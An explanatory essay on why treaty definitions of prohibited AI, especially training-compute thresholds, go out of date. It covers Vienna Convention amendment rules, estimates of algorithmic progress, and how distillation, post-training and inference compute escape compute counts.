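# The moving-target problem for AI definitions in international law

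## What a treaty definition does and how it goes out of date

The moving-target problem for AI definitions is the difficulty of writing an international agreement on AI whose terms still cover the right systems after the technology changes. A treaty that prohibits some kind of AI needs a treaty definition, meaning the words or numbers that determine what its obligations apply to. States negotiate this definition once and may be bound by it for decades, while AI developers change their methods from month to month.

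Suppose that a group of states bans the training of any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic in a computation). The total used in training is a key determinant of what a large model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for halting training runs above a set size. The drafters choose 10²⁴ because every model that worries them took more than that to train. Suppose also that each year researchers find ways to get the same result with a third of the computation, an illustrative rate. After three years, the computation needed has fallen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A company can then use about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with the same abilities as one that originally took just over 10²⁴, and the treaty does not forbid it.

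*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an unofficial draft treaty with commentary, estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, the banned run would need 1,600 chips for a week, and the later one about 60.

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total FLOP this process takes, and a limit on it, such as 10²⁴, is a compute threshold. Post-training is the further training that developers usually do after the first large run to make the model follow instructions or reason at length. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and the computation this uses is inference compute. Capability is what the model can do, such as writing working software or planning a laboratory procedure. The drafters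 in the example cared about capability, but they based their limit on training compute because they could count it.

### What the definition has to do

A treaty's definition sets the extent of each state's obligations. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (concluded in 1969, in force since January 1980), which contains the general rules for making and interpreting treaties, requires parties to perform those obligations in good faith.

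Governments also have to enforce the treaty's definition at home, since companies train most of the large models. Officials need it to decide which data centres to inspect and which licences to refuse. A state that copies the definition loosely into its own statute risks breaching the treaty, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using domestic law to justify a failure to perform.

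When one party accuses another of cheating, a tribunal, or just the other governments, will also use the definition to judge the accusation. That judgement matters because Article 60 allows the other parties, if they all agree, to suspend or end a multilateral treaty after a material breach. The company's run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP does not give them that right, however alarming the resulting model is.

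### Changing the words

The obvious remedy is to lower the number by amending the treaty's text. Under Article 39, the parties can amend a treaty by agreement, following the same rules as for making one. All parties must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in the negotiation. States that want the change then usually ratify it, which means they declare themselves bound internationally. In many countries, the legislature has to approve ratification first.

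Under Article 40(4), the provision that matters most for AI, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Suppose states A, B and C are parties to the 10²⁴ ban, and A and B ratify an amendment lowering the limit to 3 × 10²². The new limit applies between A and B, but the old one still applies between C and each of them, so C may train with more than thirty times the compute that A and B now allow each other. A state that joins after the amendment owes the lower limit to A and B and the higher one to C, unless it declares otherwise. Article 41 also lets A and B modify the treaty between themselves alone, as long as the treaty does not prohibit this, C's rights and obligations stay the same, and the change does not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

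A patchwork like this is tolerable for some subjects, but it looks much worse for a ban on dangerous AI, because the state that gains most from the gap has the least reason to ratify the amendment. If C keeps the old limit, A and B may also decline to tighten theirs, and the amendment would then fail even among its supporters.

A dissatisfied party also cannot easily withdraw from a treaty because the technology has changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. A state that signed an AI treaty in the 2020s would struggle to argue that it did not foresee better algorithms, though it might try arguing that it did not foresee how quickly they would improve.

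Ratification also adds to the "update lag", the time between a change in the technology and the entry into force of a revised definition. If A and B need another three years to bring their amendment into force, and the illustrative rate holds, the run that matters will by then take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so their new limit will be more than twenty times too high on the day it takes effect.

All of this is only the default. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and drafters have often set different rules. They usually do this with a technical annex, a part of the treaty that holds lists, numbers or methods. The parties can often change an annex by an easier procedure than the main text.

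### Four ways to define prohibited AI

A definition by input describes what goes into a system. The leading example is the compute threshold, which is practical because an inspector can estimate FLOP from chips, electricity and running time without examining the model.

Drafters can instead name a technique. They might forbid reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, above some scale. Engineers would understand the clause when the treaty was signed, and it would stay useful as long as developers kept using the technique. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as a precedent, is an extreme case of definition by name. It included a table of the individual ships that the parties had to scrap. Nobody could dispute which ships the table covered, but it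 did not cover any whose construction began later.

A behavioural term, such as "autonomous" or "self-improving", defines a system by what it does or can do. Such terms come closest to describing what governments fear. They also ought to survive a change in method better than a numerical threshold, because a system that improves itself fits the term however its makers built it. But somebody has to test for the behaviour, and "autonomous" has no unit of measurement, so two competent testers may disagree about whether a system qualifies.

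A purpose-based definition covers anything made or held for a prohibited purpose, whatever the technique, and an effect-based definition covers anything that brings about a prohibited effect. Much ordinary law already works like this. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) gives the example of murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and points out that most new technology doesn't require the law to change. States could likewise prohibit any AI system built to design biological weapons. General-purpose models are hard to define by purpose because their makers build them for nearly everything at once. Many proposals for a ban also respond to the fear that a system will do harm nobody intended, which a test of purpose would miss.

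### Three ways a definition goes out of date

A definition is under-inclusive when it fails to cover something its drafters meant to cover. In the opening example, the cheap model poses the same danger as earlier models, but the numerical threshold no longer covers it.

The same threshold can also be over-inclusive. As chips get cheaper, a group of hospitals might one day use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only reads medical scans. The treaty would forbid the training run even though the model doesn't pose the danger the rule was meant to prevent, and parties would face pressure to make exceptions or ignore violations. Changing the threshold does not fix both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, because a limit low enough to catch dangerous models trained with less compute also catches more harmless ones.

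The remaining failure is that the term stops picking out one clear thing. David Friedman, an economist who writes on law, argued in *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001) that new technology can change facts on which a law tacitly depends, and so leave its categories "obsolete, even meaningless". A limit on "a training run", for example, depends on training having a start and an end. Suppose a developer updates a model every night from the previous day's conversations with users. Two inspectors could both read the text honestly and still disagree. One may count a single run that has lasted for years and is far over the limit, while the other may count a thousand small runs that are each well under it.

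Political decisions can change how a term is used even when the technology stays the same. In writing on AI safety, "superintelligence" has generally meant a system far more capable than any human. In September 2026 the White House said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A ban on "superintelligence" drafted in 2025 would seem to cover ordinary chatbots if read using the official American terminology of 2026. Drafters can guard against this particular problem by defining the term in the text,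 since Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning where the parties intended one.

### Origins of the idea

Scholars were studying how law keeps pace with technology long before anyone drafted an AI treaty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: society can steer a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, steering it has become slow and expensive. A related idea is the "pacing problem", which *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a commentator's blog post, defines as innovation increasingly outrunning the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. Bennett Moses objects that people rarely explain what "keeping up" would mean. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) divides the issue into separate legal problems, including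 uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolete rules. *Structuring Techlaw*, by Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, offers a general framework for law and new technology. It counts processes and techniques as technology alongside machines, so a better training algorithm is as much a new technology as a better chip. Crootof has also written an essay on treaties, *Jurisprudential space junk*, whose title suggests debris left in orbit after it has stopped being useful. Matthijs Maas brought this line of work to AI in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), which asks whether AI would develop, displace or destroy the international legal order.

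### The diplomatic position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no binding international agreement contained a technical definition of prohibited AI. The closest thing to a general AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, defines an "artificial intelligence system" but leaves each party to assess whether any particular use calls for a ban. Governments had otherwise produced declarations and promises to talk, most of them about "guardrails" and human control.

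The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Ben Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

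The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerns weapons, and its scope is already unclear. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it the next day in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions", then that there would be no autonomy for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" would start without a human. Choosing a single target is surely a military decision but may not be a major operation, so a treaty could cover or exclude an autonomous drone depending on which phrase it used.

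States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November without opening treaty negotiations on AI weapons. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the conference settled on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), by Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and colleagues, notes that the outgoing UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has repeatedly called for guardrails and for AI to remain under human control.

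Britain's proposal is the fullest of these, but it also lacks a definition. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails: AI that does what people want and that they can correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for good rather than harm. Burnham also warned of "Recursive Self Improvement", meaning systems that could build themselves without human control. This is a behavioural term, and the announcement gives no test for it. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Numerical thresholds appear only in unofficial texts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the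 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would monitor training from 10²² FLOP and forbid post-training above 10²³.

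## How better algorithms wear down a compute threshold

Governments already use compute thresholds in domestic law, though only to trigger duties such as reporting and testing. The US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains in detail why training compute suits regulators better than the alternatives.

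Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is practical. Large training runs are so expensive that companies plan them closely, and they can calculate the FLOP in advance from the size of the model and its training data. A regulator can therefore act before the model exists, which it couldn't do if it relied on testing the model's abilities. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code. The expense also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and $7 million for one of 10²⁵.

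These conveniences would matter little if training compute were unrelated to danger. The two are linked by scaling laws, the observed patterns in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler grant that each of these relationships is imprecise, and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

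A developer can use less compute to stay under a limit without losing capability only if its methods improve. Methods do improve, and researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that also covers better data. Its yearly rate, g, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In the opening example, g was 3.

### The erosion formula

Suppose a capability needs C₀ FLOP today. It will need C₀/g after one year, C₀/g² after two, and C₀/gᵗ after t years. It slips under a threshold T once C₀/gᵗ has fallen to T, which happens when gᵗ = C₀/T. Taking logarithms gives the time:

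t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g)

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The compute requirement has to fall by a factor of 100 before the capability is legal to train. That takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2 years if it falls by a factor of 10, and 1.1 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

The choice of 10²⁴ is realistic but strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Under a limit of 10²⁷, training a model with the capability in the example would be legal on the day the treaty was signed. The table shows how many years it would take to become legal under the two lower limits.

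| Yearly factor g | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Here, an error in g changes the wait more than an error in C₀ does. If the capability really takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait at g = 3 grows by one year. If g is really 10, the wait shrinks by more than half.

Lowering the limit solves only part of the problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a treaty would leave small groups of chips unmonitored, and that as training requires less compute, these would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.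 The regime he describes therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, and he thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### How researchers estimate g

To estimate g, a researcher needs to know the training compute, capability and release date of many models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains that good data are scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish new models.

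Ho was also the lead author of the most familiar estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper covered hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could make the estimate much too high or much too low. Ho now calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

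A newer method overcomes the short useful life of benchmarks by linking them together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises or falls along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability moves above or below that difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

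The team then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because within each generation Meta used one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With capability held fixed, a rise in b means that F can fall, and it falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

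That central figure depends heavily on k. The first LLaMA generation alone gives a g of about 5, the second gives 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Across all three, the uncertainty ranges from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models that used the best methods of their time, instead of the most capable models, the central figure rose to 9.

The highest estimates come from tracking the least compute needed to reach a given capability level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each of several levels through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. For 2023 to 2025, the median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a factor of about 60. Each line is fitted to few models. In comments on the post's LessWrong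 version, the author defended the result by pointing to levels that exclude the most doubtful compute figures, which still give factors of 16 to 26. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Published estimates of g vary widely. Barnett quotes a range of 3 to 60, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by many governments, gives 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all either 3 or 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ho surveyed the literature, found error bars from 1.1 to 300, and settled on a best guess of 10 with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, while admitting that the answer might be different on another day. Across that interval, the compute needed for the capability in the example would take between 14 months and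 six and a half years to fall below the 10²⁴ limit.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the spread comes from counting different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first large training run. The best guess of 10 also covers post-training, where developers have lately made some of their largest gains and where almost no public compute data exist. The estimates also depend on how capability is measured. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, became 700 times cheaper by 2026, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year. But predicting text as well as GPT-2 did is far below any capability a treaty would ban.

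The choice between measuring leading models and measuring followers that use less compute matters more for a treaty. A forecaster predicting how good next year's best model will be should look at the leaders. The erosion formula concerns the followers, because it gives the date at which somebody can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. A drafter should therefore take MIRI's high numbers seriously, even though they are shaky. One reason to discount them is that some of the followers may have learned from the outputs of models that used more compute, and a ban that stopped those models would remove that source of training data.

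The formula also treats g as constant, but g may change because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each one-point gain on a standard index of capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and think it has been rising.

### Gains that depend on scale

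DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At g = 10, it should have needed about a million times less compute for the same result, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Better data may explain much of the reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation and tests it by experiment. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

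They began with ablations, replacing one improvement at a time with its older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (prediction error). Their test model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function (the step that decides how strongly each unit responds) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The largest single reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the model rescales its internal signals. Different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

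The gains also overlapped. The team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. If the separately estimated gains had multiplied, the Transformer would have needed 21.7 times less compute, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team could not test, such as better data, brings the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 paper had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

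To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and the floor is the error no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. At equal loss, the factor by which the Transformer reduces compute is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. A modern Transformer and one built with 2017-era parts had almost the same exponent, so the many small improvements since 2017 seem to help large and small runs about equally.

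The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 per year. The first two improvements, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20.

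The weak point is the extrapolation. Ho, discussing the first version of the paper, notes that it extends results from tiny runs across five orders of magnitude. Even with the curve fixed to pass through a measured point, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000. The idea has some separate support in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, in which a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

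If the finding is right, the erosion formula overstates how fast the compute needed for small runs falls. Cunningham and colleagues restate the finding as a g of about 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. With a g of 1.5, the compute needed for the capability in the example would stay above the 10²⁴ limit for more than 11 years.

But "small" in these experiments means about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ is about 77 times higher than the 2023 scale to which the team extended its curves, so a developer just under the limit would still get nearly the full benefit of every known scale-dependent method. But the cap would stop further growth in scale. If most past progress came from using a few inventions with ever more compute, that source of progress would end. Gundlach and colleagues add that a cap would make new inventions harder to find, because a method that works well at large scale can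 show little benefit in a small test. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

However, g under a cap could turn out higher than the historical record implies. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so developers had strong reason to look for methods that worked at scale and little reason to look for ones that helped only small runs. A treaty that froze budgets would change these incentives, and researchers might then find savings at 10²³ FLOP that nobody had looked for.

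Nobody has tested this directly, since no cap has ever been in force, but some evidence supports it. Ho observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Ho also thinks automated researchers could plausibly find ways around a shortage of compute. People do work on small-scale efficiency when they have a reason to. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Gundlach warns that the contest misses scale-dependent effects and that benchmark hacking affects its results. This evidence is thin, but it is enough that a drafter should not count on a g of 1.5 for a decade.

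### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, judged compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main evidence was that small models kept outperforming large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, and such cases were becoming more common on a public leaderboard. She also objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number, and that the rules did not specify how to count FLOP.

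Hooker instead proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, took up the idea of dynamic thresholds.

Heim and Koessler replied that the essay "lacks nuance" about the purpose of thresholds, which they defend as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the regulator and test the model, and what else it must do should depend on the results. A mistake at the first stage leads to some unnecessary testing, and under the EU's rules the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

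Some defenders of compute thresholds agree with Hooker that the threshold will need to change, but they think the right direction is unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models now need less compute to reach the same capability. But better algorithms also let more start-ups and universities train capable models, which is a reason to raise it so that regulators don't have to oversee them all. Both sides expect a fixed threshold to go out of date, and they differ mostly over whether a crude filter is worth having in the meantime.

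Evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's view of how fast the link between compute and risk weakens. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That is within the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler had allowed for post-training, but the American threshold is itself only ten times the European one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the erosion of thresholds by better algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

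A fixed threshold is also going out of date because more models are exceeding it. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and only a handful met the European threshold of 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed the American threshold and 165 the European one by the end of 2028, which could strain the agencies that oversee them.

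However, the correlation that Heim and Koessler rely on still holds. In the data of Ho and colleagues, capability still rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, large runs matter more than previously thought. No better filter has appeared, either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that cost and compute may be the only tenable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises existing thresholds for ignoring what happens after training, but still keeps them to pick out models that may be highly capable.

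This defence is hard to apply to a ban. If a treaty forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, no later test can correct the threshold's errors, so a crude measure alone decides what is banned. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), whose lead author was Koessler, argues that compute thresholds should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler also hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal. That would favour a threshold closer to 10²⁷ for a ban, while algorithmic progress favours 10²⁴ or below. The drafters of a ban could answer that a test comes too late if creating the model is itself dangerous, which is why Barnett would control training.

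Hooker's self-adjusting threshold does not suit a ban either. It is based on the models developers released that year, which would all already be below the limit under a working ban. A percentile rule would then outlaw the largest permitted models every year, whether or not they had become dangerous, and the limit would fall at a pace unrelated to g.

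## Capability that a count of training compute leaves out

The erosion formula requires a figure for a model's training compute, which can be determined only once people agree which computations to count. A modern model benefits from a good deal of computation outside its own training run, including computation used to train an older model whose outputs it learned from, to generate its training data, and to run it after release.

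The usual estimate of training compute covers one model and depends only on its size and the amount of text it was trained on, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the standard approximations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹², or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, whether the tokens came from old newspapers or from the best AI model in the world.

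### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. In the strict version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. More often, it trains on text the teacher wrote, a kind of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The student gains part of the teacher's ability. This takes compute for the teacher's original training, for running the teacher to produce the data, and for the student's own training, but the 6ND formula counts only the last of these.

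The transfer can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil it. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so by the formulas above it needs about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate those tokens. A student model with 32 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on them. Together that is less than a three-thousandth of R1's training compute, although it leaves out the pre-training the student needs first. A model of that size from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, distilled from R1, scored 94.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against R1's 71.5%.

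It is less clear how much compute distillation saves overall. Epoch AI found that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute for a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for a given MATH score. This wide gap suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed too. Very small student models also lose much more ability. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on GPQA.

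*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model typically takes several times, or even tens of times, more chips and training time than distillation.

Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that distillation is becoming less important. He says developers use a teacher model's outputs mainly to get a student model started in a new domain, then train the student with a long process of reinforcement learning. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If he is right, a count of training compute will leave out less of the student's capability, because the count includes the student's own reinforcement learning.

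A model can also generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played against itself, searching through possible moves to play better than its neural network could alone, and then trained on the results. According to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took 10¹¹. A count of the training step alone would miss more than 99% of the computation. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that repeating a similar loop many times in language models may lead to explosive growth in capability.

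### Post-training

A count that covers all of development includes post-training, but post-training often takes so little compute that the total barely increases. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. They also examine Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built by post-training a model of the same size. One stage, which taught the model to prefer the better of two answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

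Gains on a single skill can be much larger. In one cited experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a mathematics benchmark after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Post-training used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, a share at the high end.

When limits are a factor of ten apart, even an extra 20% of training compute rarely moves a model across one. Changing the counting rule would not fix this, because the count is already accurate. A separate, lower limit on post-training, like the one in the draft treaty mentioned earlier, could help.

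### Inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its parameters, by using more compute on each answer. The model can reason for longer, or the developer can sample many answers and choose the best. Neither method adds to the count of training compute.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

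A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. The research behind the rule puts the coefficient between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The rule also stops applying once more inference compute no longer improves a method's results. The gains are largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for tasks that take people a long time.

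Hacking is one task that AI models do better when they can use more tokens. In 2026 Lyptus Research measured how long the hacking tasks that models could handle would take a human. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. This measure had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times the tokens raised it about as much as ten months of progress.

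Reasoning models, which combine new post-training with more inference, have also sped up progress in general. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

Adding inference to the training total would not help much. If a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters spends ten million tokens on one task, at 2N FLOP per token (where N is the number of parameters), it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is one five-hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, even though the tokens may make a large difference to the result. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that inference often substantially outweighs training for leading models, so if the total included every query from every user, a model would pass the limit just because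 many people used it.

Ord also objects on principle that existing thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone was using the model. He suggests a lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but concedes that this would be more complex and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's non-statutory code addresses inference.

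### One student under three counting rules

Suppose a student model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP learned partly from text generated by a teacher model, which was itself trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that generating the text took 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's total is 3 × 10²³ FLOP if the rule counts only its own training, 5 × 10²³ if the rule also counts generating the text, and about 5.05 × 10²⁵ if it counts the teacher's training as well.

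| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²³? | Over 10²⁴? | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plus data generation | 5 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plus teacher's training | 5.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

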